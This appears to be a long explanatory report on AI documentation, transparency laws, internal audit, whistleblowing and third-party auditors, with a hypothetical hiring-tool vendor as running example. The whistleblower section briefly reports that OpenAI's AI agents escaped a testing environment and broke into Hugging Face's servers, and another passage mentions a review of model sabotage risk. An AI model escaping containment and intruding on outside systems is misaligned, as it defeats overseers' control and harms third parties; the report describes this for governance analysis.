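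Annex XI sets out what the authorities can see, and Annex XII sets out what customers get. Both lists include the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, its licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* adds the main design choices, how the developer obtained and selected the data and checked it for bias, the computing power used in training, and the model's energy consumption. The European Commission's *Annex XII* omits these but includes the maximum size of the model's inputs. For models with systemic risk, the authorities' version must also describe in detail the evaluations and their results, along with any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

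Trade secrets explain most of these omissions, since a customer may also be a competitor. But the hiring vendor would still want to know the methods for detecting bias in the training data. Annex XII is only a minimum, and Article 53 also requires the developer to tell customers enough to understand the model's limitations and meet their own legal duties. The vendor can therefore ask for more, and should do so before signing the contract.

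In the public training summary, developers use the AI Office's template to name large public datasets and the web domains they scraped most heavily, but they don't have to list individual works. A novelist may learn that a developer scraped a particular site without finding out whether her book was in the data.

Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes a form for the items in both annexes. The *Model Documentation Form* shows whether each item is meant for customers, the AI Office or national authorities. Developers must offer customers their part without being asked. Authorities receive theirs only if the AI Office requests it, and the request must state its legal basis and purpose. A developer could therefore have complete documentation that nobody outside the company has read.

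The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers only the few developers whose models pose systemic risk. They send the AI Office a safety report on each model, without waiting to be asked, that describes the risks they assessed, how they reduced them, and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The public sees at most a summary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the chapter requires a full risk management process before a release or a major update, and considers this far beyond current industry practice. The benefit depends on how many developers adopt the code.

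### What the US transparency reports contain

California, New York and Illinois require almost the same public report. The New York and Illinois laws use nearly the same wording as California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

| Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers must also summarise |
|---|---|
| Its website | Its assessments of catastrophic risk |
| A way to contact it | The results of those assessments |
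| The model's release date | How far outside evaluators took part |
| Supported languages | Other steps it took under its safety framework |
| Types of output, such as text or images | |
| Intended uses | |
| General restrictions on use | |

A smaller developer could fit the whole report in a few lines. It might give a web address and a contact form, and state that the model was released on 3 March 2027, works in English and Spanish, handles text and images, is intended for general assistance, and must not be used for weapons development. Much of this would be in the advertising anyway. The report would look the same whether the developer had tested the model carefully or not at all.

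The summaries from large developers are much more informative, but they cover only "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without human oversight. Discrimination doesn't qualify, so if the hiring vendor builds on a frontier model that consistently undervalues women's CVs, the developer can leave this out of its report and still comply with all three laws.

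Developers also decide how much to write. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers had to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but the bill didn't require any particular answer. Illinois added a requirement that large developers provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. Researchers could then compare many reports automatically, but only if developers describe their assessments in similar terms, which the law doesn't require.

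In all three states, a developer can comply by including the required information in a larger publication, such as a system card, the report that many AI companies already issue with a new model. This avoids duplication, but a reader may have to search a long document for the few paragraphs the law requires. A table showing where each item appears would solve this and take almost no work to produce.

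Developers who redact anything they publish must also describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This ban gives smaller developers a reason to say nothing about safety, since they aren't required to and silence can't violate it.

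In Illinois, the duty to publish transparency reports starts a year before the duty to have a safety framework (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). During 2027, large developers will therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little in practice, since California already requires such frameworks.

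### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

These documents began as voluntary proposals by researchers. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones that accompany electronic components. It would record why and how the dataset's makers collected the data and what the dataset should not be used for. A year later Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards, short reports that give a model's intended uses and break down its performance by group. System cards came later and describe a whole product, including its filters and safeguards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023.

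Lawmakers adopted the terms used in the original proposals but only some of their contents. Annex IV refers to "datasheets" for training data and requires accuracy figures for particular groups, much as the proposals did. The US laws allow a transparency report to appear in a model card or system card, but don't require the breakdown by group that was the main point of model cards.

### How complete the documents are

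Voluntary documentation has tended to leave out what a reader most needs to judge a model. In a 2024 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Many of the cards came from small teams or individuals, so the result is weak evidence about the largest companies. The pattern makes sense because a developer already knows how it trained its model, whereas finding the model's limitations takes extra work and disclosing them may put off users.

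New York's legislators drew a similar conclusion about the large developers. The findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) state that the major companies already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. The bill contains no measurements to support this.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023 to measure how much AI developers disclose. The index checks public information about major developers against 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it after release. Seven basic facts would satisfy few of these indicators. The index does not measure whether the disclosures are true or the model is safe. Its total gives every indicator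 equal weight, so a company can make up for silence about its training data by being open about less sensitive matters.

No index of this kind yet exists for high-risk systems such as the hiring tool, because the technical files are confidential and the duty to write them has not started. Some faults are easy to predict, and the most common may be a missing or mismatched version number. For example, the vendor might test version 3.1, sell version 3.2, and leave the old result in the file. The test and signature would be genuine but would apply to a version no longer on sale.

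Claims without criteria are harder to spot because they sound like results. If a file describes the tool as "highly accurate across all groups", it should also state the accuracy for each group and the lowest figure the vendor would have accepted. Without those figures, the vendor could have written the same sentence after a bad test.

Files also become outdated, because the vendor writes most of the file under a deadline before the first sale, and the engineers then keep changing the tool with no deadline for updating the description. The Act requires the vendor to record relevant changes and to include a monitoring plan, for which the Commission must publish a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to hiring tools. A more reliable safeguard is to make the release software block any version that lacks a signed test report. An inspector can quickly check whether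 the file is outdated by finding the version number in yesterday's log and asking for that version's test report.

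## Reviewing the system inside the company

A block on untested releases does little good if the people under pressure to release can switch it off. Banks, airlines and drug companies have faced similar problems for decades. They usually separate the staff who take a risk from the staff who question it, and have a third group check both. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, calls this the three lines model.

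### The three lines

At the hiring vendor, the first line is the engineers and product managers who build and sell the ranking tool and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is the compliance and risk staff, who write the rules, monitor the work and challenge the engineers' decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether everyone else is managing the risks properly and reports to the board. All three lines work at the same time, despite the numbering.

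| Group | Can find what an outsider would miss | Is poorly placed to report |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and product managers | Tests that went badly and never reached the file; shortcuts before a deadline | That their own product should wait |
| Compliance and risk staff | Patterns across products, such as a team that keeps asking for exceptions | That senior managers overruled them |
| Internal auditors | Gaps between the written procedures and what staff really do | Faults in controls they helped design; failures by the board itself |

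Of these reviewers, compliance staff are the ones whose independence is easiest to overrate. Some companies let the chief compliance officer report directly to the board, which helps, but the IIA says such roles "are never fully independent from management". If the vendor's compliance officer agreed in spring that data from two clients would be enough for the bias test, she can't neutrally judge that decision in autumn. Internal auditors avoid this conflict by making no management decisions and not giving assurance on work they were recently responsible for.

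None of these groups normally reports to the public. Internal auditors could find that the tool undervalues people with career gaps, but a rejected applicant would never learn this unless the company chose to disclose it or the law required it to.

### An internal review, step by step

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out the best-known procedure for auditing an AI system from inside. Most of them worked at Google, and they borrowed heavily from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Their audit takes place before launch, while the company can still change the product or abandon it. Applied to the hiring tool, it would run as follows:

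1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the tool is for, which principles or legal duties they will judge it against, and whom it could harm. That includes applicants who never learn that software ranked them. Outside experts and people from the affected groups take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions.
2. **Mapping.** The auditors record who built each part and who made which decisions, and interview them. They also begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a table in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and what would follow. One entry might be that a career gap lowers an applicant's rank even when it has no bearing on the job.
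3. **Collecting documents.** They compare the files the team has with a list of those it should have, including datasheets and model cards.
4. **Testing.** They go after the weak points from the table, for example by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap. They rate each risk high, medium or low according to its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reporting.** They set the results against the criteria from the first step, write a summary report, and agree a plan for fixes with the engineers.

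The framework has no separate stage for checking that the fixes happen, so the company has to add one. Each finding needs an owner, a deadline and a description of the evidence that would close it. For example, if a career gap pushes a CV down 30 places and the engineers retrain the model to fix this, the auditors should repeat the test with new pairs of CVs as well as the old ones, because the engineers may have trained the model on the old ones. Overdue findings should go to the board.

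Raji and colleagues apply the method to projects for two imaginary clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The smile detector's dataset is fairly balanced by sex, but about 78% of the people in it are 45 or younger, an imbalance that an overall accuracy figure would hide. The other wants software to screen reports of child abuse, and the audit might end with that project being cancelled. These examples make the method easy to follow, but they don't show that it prevents harm. The paper also doesn't specify how similar the results for different groups must be.

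Its suggestion that auditors may sometimes write missing documents themselves looks unwise. An auditor who wrote the description of the training data would be relying on her own work, which is the conflict the IIA's rules are meant to prevent. Having the engineers write it takes longer but keeps the two roles separate.

### Internal audit at frontier AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced models hold security certificates, and outsiders test their models extensively. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find little evidence that anyone gives assurance about the companies' controls as a whole. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to assign responsibility for this assurance and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them decide who does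 the work. The paper breaks that decision into four parts.

| Choice | Options | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model; the systems around it, such as access controls; governance, such as who approves a release | Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but cost the most and go out of date fastest |
| Staffing | Employees; a mix of employees and outside specialists; an outside firm | Employees know the company and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders look more independent |
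| Frequency | Yearly; quarterly or twice a year; on demand; continuous and automated | Frequent audits stay current, but take staff away from other safety work |
| Access | Policies and organisation charts; procedures; interviews and incident records; logs, code and model weights | More access supports firmer conclusions, but a leak would do more damage |

An audit that examines only governance is cheap but can be badly misleading. Before attackers breached the credit bureau Equifax in 2017, the company had risk registers and incident-handling procedures but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Boeing had documented procedures for the 737 MAX, and only audits of actual practice revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them. Auditors who can't see logs or test results may miss such failures, so they should state that they offer only limited assurance.

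Audits are harder to time at an AI company than at a bank. The paper cites roughly 110 days between major model releases, so a company would release about three models between yearly audits. Gomez and colleagues would keep the yearly cycle for governance, audit the model more often, and automate checks of logs and access controls. They suggest a narrower review, lasting six to eight weeks, for an unexpected incident. Someone would also have to audit the software that runs the automated checks.

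For staffing, the paper favours an internal chief auditor who brings in outside specialists, and it rates this mix as a low risk to independence. That rating seems generous given the paper's own example, in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. A reviewer in that position can spot a weak argument but will struggle to notice a test result that the company left out. The paper's ratings are judgments drawn from other industries, not measurements of audits at AI companies.

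A small vendor probably can't afford an audit department. It could follow the British bank Monzo, which outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, then shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

### How banks check their models

Writers on AI governance often cite banks, which use statistical models to price loans and predict losses, as an example of internal review. They usually say that separate staff must challenge a model before the bank may use it. US guidance from 2011 came close to this by advising banks to choose validators with no stake in whether the model passed.

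The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced the earlier guidance in April and is looser. The regulators now hold that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its staff. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent business need may start earlier if it monitors the model's limitations more closely and sets suitable controls. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents.

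The most useful idea for other companies is "effective challenge", which requires the person who challenges a model to have relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. Expertise and standing are both necessary because a junior analyst who finds a fault may be ignored, and a senior manager with the authority to act may not understand the statistics. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and monitor it in use. Internal auditors check that this work is rigorous but don't repeat it.

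The Federal Reserve also expects banks to validate models they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code. The employer in Milan could do the same by running its own blind comparison with experienced recruiters instead of relying on the vendor's.

The comparison with hiring is limited, however. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank that underestimates how many borrowers will default loses its own money, so it has a reason to want a harsh validator. A vendor whose tool rejects good applicants may lose nothing, since such mistakes are rarely discovered.

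### What the EU and Illinois require

Article 17 of the AI Act lists thirteen elements that the hiring vendor's quality management system must contain. They include a strategy for complying with the Act, procedures for managing data and risks, the reporting of serious incidents, and tests before, during and after development. Another is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The vendor may scale the system to its size. Banks can meet most of the duty through the internal governance rules that EU financial law already imposes on them.

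Article 17 doesn't require the vendor to have an internal auditor, though an auditor would have plenty to check here. A company could probably comply by writing all thirteen parts and having its head of product approve them. Outside bodies certify management systems, but the Act doesn't require this vendor to use one.

The Illinois General Assembly focused more on who holds power inside the company. From 2028, the outside auditors of large frontier developers must assess internal controls in detail, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law's requirements. An auditor can check designation by reading an organisation chart. The statute doesn't define empowerment, so the auditor will have to look for evidence beyond a job description, such as whether the person has staff and a budget, sees the test results before the company announces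 a release date, and has ever stopped a release.

### Why independence is the central weakness

Internal reviewers depend on the company they review for their income. Raji and colleagues concede that auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and warn that audits can become a way of managing the company's reputation. Companies can reduce this conflict of interest but can't remove it.

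Under the IIA's model, the chief auditor reports to the board, which hires and fires her, approves the audit plan and its resources, and meets with her without management present. Without these rules, an auditor who criticised a launch might be criticising the person who sets her salary. The rules protect her less when the chief executive controls the board, as founders of young companies often do.

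The way internal auditors are paid can compromise their independence even when they report to the right people. Gomez and colleagues want them insulated from incentives tied to developing or releasing models. This is difficult at a start-up that pays its staff partly in shares. An auditor who holds shares worth several years' salary gains from a successful launch, even if her bonus doesn't depend on it. Paying auditors only in cash would solve this, but it would make them harder to recruit.

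The power to block a release fits better with compliance or risk staff than with internal auditors. Auditors who blocked a release would be taking a management decision, and couldn't give an independent opinion on it later. Senior managers will want to be able to override a block, sometimes for good reasons. The company should record every override, with the name of the person who ordered it, and send the record to the board. Internal auditors can then count the overrides and examine the worst ones.

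### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

When internal routes fail, employees may raise their concerns outside the company. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), they asked AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. About half of the signers stayed anonymous.

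The Illinois General Assembly has since granted narrower protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They may tell state or federal authorities, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators.

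Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who used it every month and report to officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the employee accuses. Enforcement is weaker because the statute doesn't list retaliation among the violations that carry a fine and creates no private right to sue. A dismissed employee would have to rely on other laws, such as the state's general Whistleblower Act.

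Staff at the European hiring vendor have stronger protection because the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Under the directive, an employer that dismisses a whistleblower must prove that it had justified grounds other than the report.

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 concerned more ordinary work, including what safety staff may tell an evaluator their company has invited in. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang.

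OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also alleged a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

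The three researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests, but only Korbak's case was clearly about contact with the evaluator, METR. He reports that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. Wang's case concerned an executive's email. The researchers' open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that she had access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

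Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers are defending their own conduct. OpenAI describes its policies as clear, but Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing them "in real time" during the investigation. If they are correct, staff had to guess what they could share. An AI company needs rules on confidential information, since a leak could expose its models to theft, but if the rules are vague, the company can also use them to justify removing a critic. A written list of what the evaluator may see, agreed before the work starts, would protect both the company and its staff.

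The Illinois statute would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, because it does not list outside evaluators as permitted recipients. California's law has a similar list. OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI at the end of October to protect whistleblowers.

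### Signs of a working review

Outsiders seldom see an internal audit report, but a customer can ask about the review before signing a contract, and a regulator can demand records. An organisation chart is weak evidence because a company can easily produce one. It is more useful to ask who can dismiss the chief auditor and how often the chief auditor met the board alone in the past year.

A long run of clean reviews should make a reader suspicious. If each review of a complicated product had only a one-in-five chance of finding a serious fault, independently of the others, twelve reviews in a row would find nothing about 7% of the time. The product may be unusually good, but more likely the reviewers aren't looking hard. A company whose review process works can usually state how many serious findings are overdue and how old the oldest one is. Its reports also list what the auditors could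 not inspect.

The hardest sign to fake is a release that the company delayed, changed or cancelled because of a review, since this costs money and leaves traces in schedules and contracts. The employer in Milan could ask the vendor for an example from the past two years, then ask to speak to whoever raised the problem. It is a bad sign if that person has left and nobody will explain why.

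## Choosing an outside auditor or certifier

An outside reviewer should be freer than an internal auditor to deliver bad news because it doesn't report to the vendor's managers, but the vendor usually chooses and pays it. Outside reviewers also do very different jobs, and a vendor can choose the review that looks most impressive for the least scrutiny. For the hiring tool, New York requires a bias audit and the EU's AI Act requires no outside review, so any other audit or certification on the vendor's website is probably voluntary.

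### What each signature means

| Reviewer | What they examine | What the signature means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | The procedures and technical file behind a product that EU law sends to an outside assessor | The product meets the legal requirements, on the evidence examined | How customers will use it (and hiring tools can't get this signature) |
| Management-system certifier | An organisation's policies, procedures and records | The organisation manages AI in the way a standard describes | Whether any particular system is accurate, fair or safe |
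| Bias auditor | Selection rates or scores by group | The auditor calculated the figures that a law or contract asks for | Whether the figures are good enough; groups outside the calculation |
| Technical evaluator | How a system behaves in tests | This version behaved this way in these tests | Situations the tests didn't cover |
| Accounting firm | A written claim by the company's managers | The evidence supports the claim, at a stated level of assurance | Anything the managers chose not to claim |

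The accounting firm's signature is the easiest to read too much into. If the vendor claims to test every release for bias, an accountant can truthfully confirm this even if every release failed. The level of assurance matters too. For "reasonable assurance", accountants gather enough evidence to state that the claim is correct in all important respects. For "limited assurance", they do less work and state only that they found nothing to suggest the claim is wrong.

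EY's *AI assessments* (2025) presents accountants as a natural choice for this work because their profession is used to taking a detached, critical view and serving the public interest. EY sells such assessments, so it would gain if buyers agreed. Accountants' training in evidence and independence carries over to AI, but it doesn't cover how to test a ranking model, so an accounting firm will need specialists for that.

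A technical evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on access. An evaluator who can only type questions into a product will miss things that one with logs and internal test results would find. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes a proposal to grade audits by "AI Assurance Levels", the lowest of which involves outside testing with limited access.

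### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The certificate AI vendors are most likely to advertise is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. To manage its AI work under the standard, an organisation should adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, review its own performance and correct what goes wrong. It also decides which of the 38 controls listed in an annex it needs, and justifies its choices in a "statement of applicability".

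An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a given system is fair or safe. The standard sets no minimum impact ratio or accuracy target. The hiring vendor could hold a valid certificate while selling a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75, as long as it had a procedure for measuring the ratio, recorded the result and followed its own rules for deciding which risks to accept. A certifier might question those rules but wouldn't normally rerun the test.

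The certificate may also cover only part of the company. A vendor that sells payroll software and a hiring tool could certify only the payroll team. The employer in Milan should therefore ask for the certificate, its exact scope and the statement of applicability. If the scope includes the hiring tool, the certificate has some value, because a vendor with working procedures is more likely to notice that its engineers have replaced a model without repeating the bias test. It still gives no presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, because only harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal do that, and ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of them.

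Certification normally takes two visits. Auditors first read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready, then return to interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check at least once a year.

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, covers the organizations that issue the certificates. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management-system certifiers, which forbids them to consult on the systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that the people who carry out the audit, and those who decide on the certificate, must understand AI technology and its risks. The certifier must also follow set rules for calculating how long an audit should take, so that it can't win clients by offering too short an audit.

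### Who checks the certifiers

National accreditation bodies, such as Accredia in Italy and UKAS in Britain, audit certifiers. They read a certifier's files, watch its auditors at work and can withdraw its accreditation. Accreditation is usually voluntary, so a firm can sell an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without it. A buyer should look for the accreditation body's mark and then check its directory to confirm that the accreditation covers AI, because some certifiers may be accredited for information security but not for AI.

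Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) finds a large loophole in a White House agreement on AI and asks who audits the AI auditors. That is the right question, though Schellman would gain business if governments insisted on accredited firms.

In the EU, a government's notifying authority must also designate each notified body. The applicant applies to the authority with an accreditation certificate or, if it has none, other proof that it is competent and independent. If satisfied, the authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. The body can start work if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if the body applied without a certificate. If doubts arise later, the Commission can investigate, and the member state may have to suspend or withdraw the designation.

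The Commission lists all notified bodies in a public database called NANDO, along with the law and product types each body is designated for. Most of them assess things like lifts, toys and medical devices. A body's four-digit number doesn't indicate what it assesses, so a manufacturer should check that its NANDO entry lists the AI Act before signing a contract.

New York City has no equivalent of either system. Local Law 144 defines when a bias auditor is independent, but the city does not license, accredit or register bias auditors, so employers have to judge an auditor's competence themselves.

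### California's register and its verification scheme

California's two laws of 9 September 2026 try to fill this gap, but published accounts of them disagree. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes AB 1405 as prohibiting any unregistered person or company from offering or conducting an AI audit. The enacted text, as CalMatters reproduces it, applies only to a "covered AI audit", which assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit that the vendor commissions for its own information, or to meet New York City's requirements, would probably fall outside it.

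To register, auditors send the state their contact details, any accreditations, the standards they apply and the basis for any claims about how accurate their methods are. The state publishes this information with a notice that it does not endorse any auditor. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary expertise, but registration does not test for it, so the state may learn that a team lacks it only after someone complains.

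The rules on conduct are more demanding:

- Auditors may not audit anything they materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- A person auditing a company may not seek or negotiate a job there during the audit.
- A firm may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months.
- The report must state what the auditors could not assess and where they lacked evidence or access.
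- Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least 10 years.

Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as a conflict of interest. Legislators also dropped a rule from earlier drafts that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. An auditor can therefore give a client a favorable report and start negotiating for a job there within days.

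AB 1405 deems licensed accountants to meet its rules on independence and most of its rules on report contents if they follow their own profession's standards. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, the Board of Accountancy investigates. The exemption avoids duplicate rules, but it means that accountants and other auditors doing the same work in California will answer to different authorities.

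SB 813 is even easier to misread, because legislators rewrote it late. The final text, as reproduced by the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, mostly requires a state agency to write criteria for designating verification organisations, and hiring one remains voluntary. CIO Dive instead reports that the law establishes how these organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Some summaries still describe a state commission on AI standards that the final version doesn't contain.

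Designated organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but may not accept terms that tie payment to the result. They must report each year on their methods and on changes in their funding. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence, so the injured person can still argue that the company's audit was poor.

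Virginia is at an earlier stage. HB 797 directs its Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how the state could license verification organisations. According to the Virginia General Assembly, the study must cover existing standards, current ways of judging whether risk controls work, practice in other states and the cost. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

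### The UK's attempt to build a profession

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which together added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. But independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market, which also includes companies that check AI systems they develop or use themselves.

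*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, from the accountants' institute ICAEW, reports that the UK government planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The government's roadmap suggested technical tools for access, transparency standards and information-sharing guidelines to help auditors get the information they need.

In June 2026, the government backed a new AI Assurance Consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the consortium's tasks for its first year, which include writing a voluntary code of ethics and describing the skills that different assurance jobs require. Bad auditors could ignore the code, but buyers could ask prospective auditors whether they follow it, and a later licensing scheme could enforce it.

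### What happens when the audited company pays

Suppose a bias auditor charges the hiring vendor €40,000 a year and expects to keep the contract for five years. If the first report contains an embarrassing figure and the vendor goes elsewhere, the auditor loses €160,000 in future fees. Even if nobody offers a bribe, the auditor has a reason to soften the report if it knows that other firms would gladly take the client.

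The best evidence that this matters comes from a study of industrial pollution in India, not AI. The state of Gujarat required heavily polluting plants to have yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo and colleagues published a randomised experiment on this system in 2013, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants. For two years, 240 plants stayed under the old rules. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

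1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

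The experiment is strong evidence that auditors slant their reports to suit the client, and that different incentives can largely stop them. It doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most. The auditors were also checking something that an engineer can measure twice and compare with a legal limit. A second auditor could similarly repeat New York's impact-ratio calculation, but nobody can yet repeat a judgment like "this company manages its AI risks well" and expect the same answer. The plants also had reason to fear a bad report, because the regulator could shut them down, whereas New York's law sets no pass mark for hiring tools.

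The PIP breast-implant scandal shows how certification can fail even without a dishonest certifier. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice on a German patient's claim, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. The patient argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

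The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a product might break the rules. A fraudulent manufacturer could exploit this, because a certifier that saw only what the company prepared was unlikely to find such evidence. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation now requires at least one unannounced audit every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits but doesn't require any of them to be unannounced.

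Concern for reputation does not always prevent bad audits, and it protects the public only when failures come to light. Defenders of the present system point to reputation, and the Transparency Coalition notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after it signed off on the books of the energy company Enron. But Andersen had signed those books for years before it collapsed, and in 2000 it earned more from Enron for other services ($27 million) than for the audit ($25 million). Enron's bankruptcy was also public, whereas a hiring tool's mistakes mostly stay hidden. Sellers of website privacy seals have benefited from a similar lack of scrutiny.

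Evaluators who take no fee may still depend on the developer, because they need access to its next model and their staff may hope for a job there. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. It finds that the rules' check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and that donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The paper describes an invented evaluator who softens a report in the hope of a job and a return invitation, which illustrates the incentive but doesn't establish that any real evaluator has done this. Some of the gaps look easy to close, since California has already banned job negotiations during an audit.

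### What to put in the contract

The vendor and the employer can't remove the conflict of interest, but a good contract reduces it. An employer relying on an audit that the vendor paid for should ask to see the terms of the audit contract.

| Term | What to agree | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The exact product and version, the offices and jobs covered, and the criteria, all fixed before testing starts | The auditor may narrow the scope after seeing early results |
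| Access | Data, logs, staff and earlier test reports, with a duty to list every refusal in the report | The vendor picks the sample of applications |
| Fees | A fixed fee, due whatever the conclusion, with most of it paid before the final report | A bonus, discount or renewal that depends on the result |
| Other services | None from the same firm during the audit; disclosure of any in the past two years | The auditor also sells the software that fixes the problems it finds |
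| Right to publish | The auditor may publish its conclusion and correct the vendor if the vendor misquotes it | The vendor can suppress the report or publish extracts |
| Rotation | A new lead auditor after a few years, and eventually a new firm | The same two people have signed for a decade |
| Ending the contract | The vendor must give written reasons for dismissing the auditor, and the next auditor may read them | The vendor can cancel without explanation once it sees a draft |

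Vendors tend to resist giving auditors the right to publish, since reports may contain trade secrets. Anthropic has proposed a workable rule for frontier developers, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what they liked, including concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. A hiring vendor could accept the same rule with a short list of protected items.

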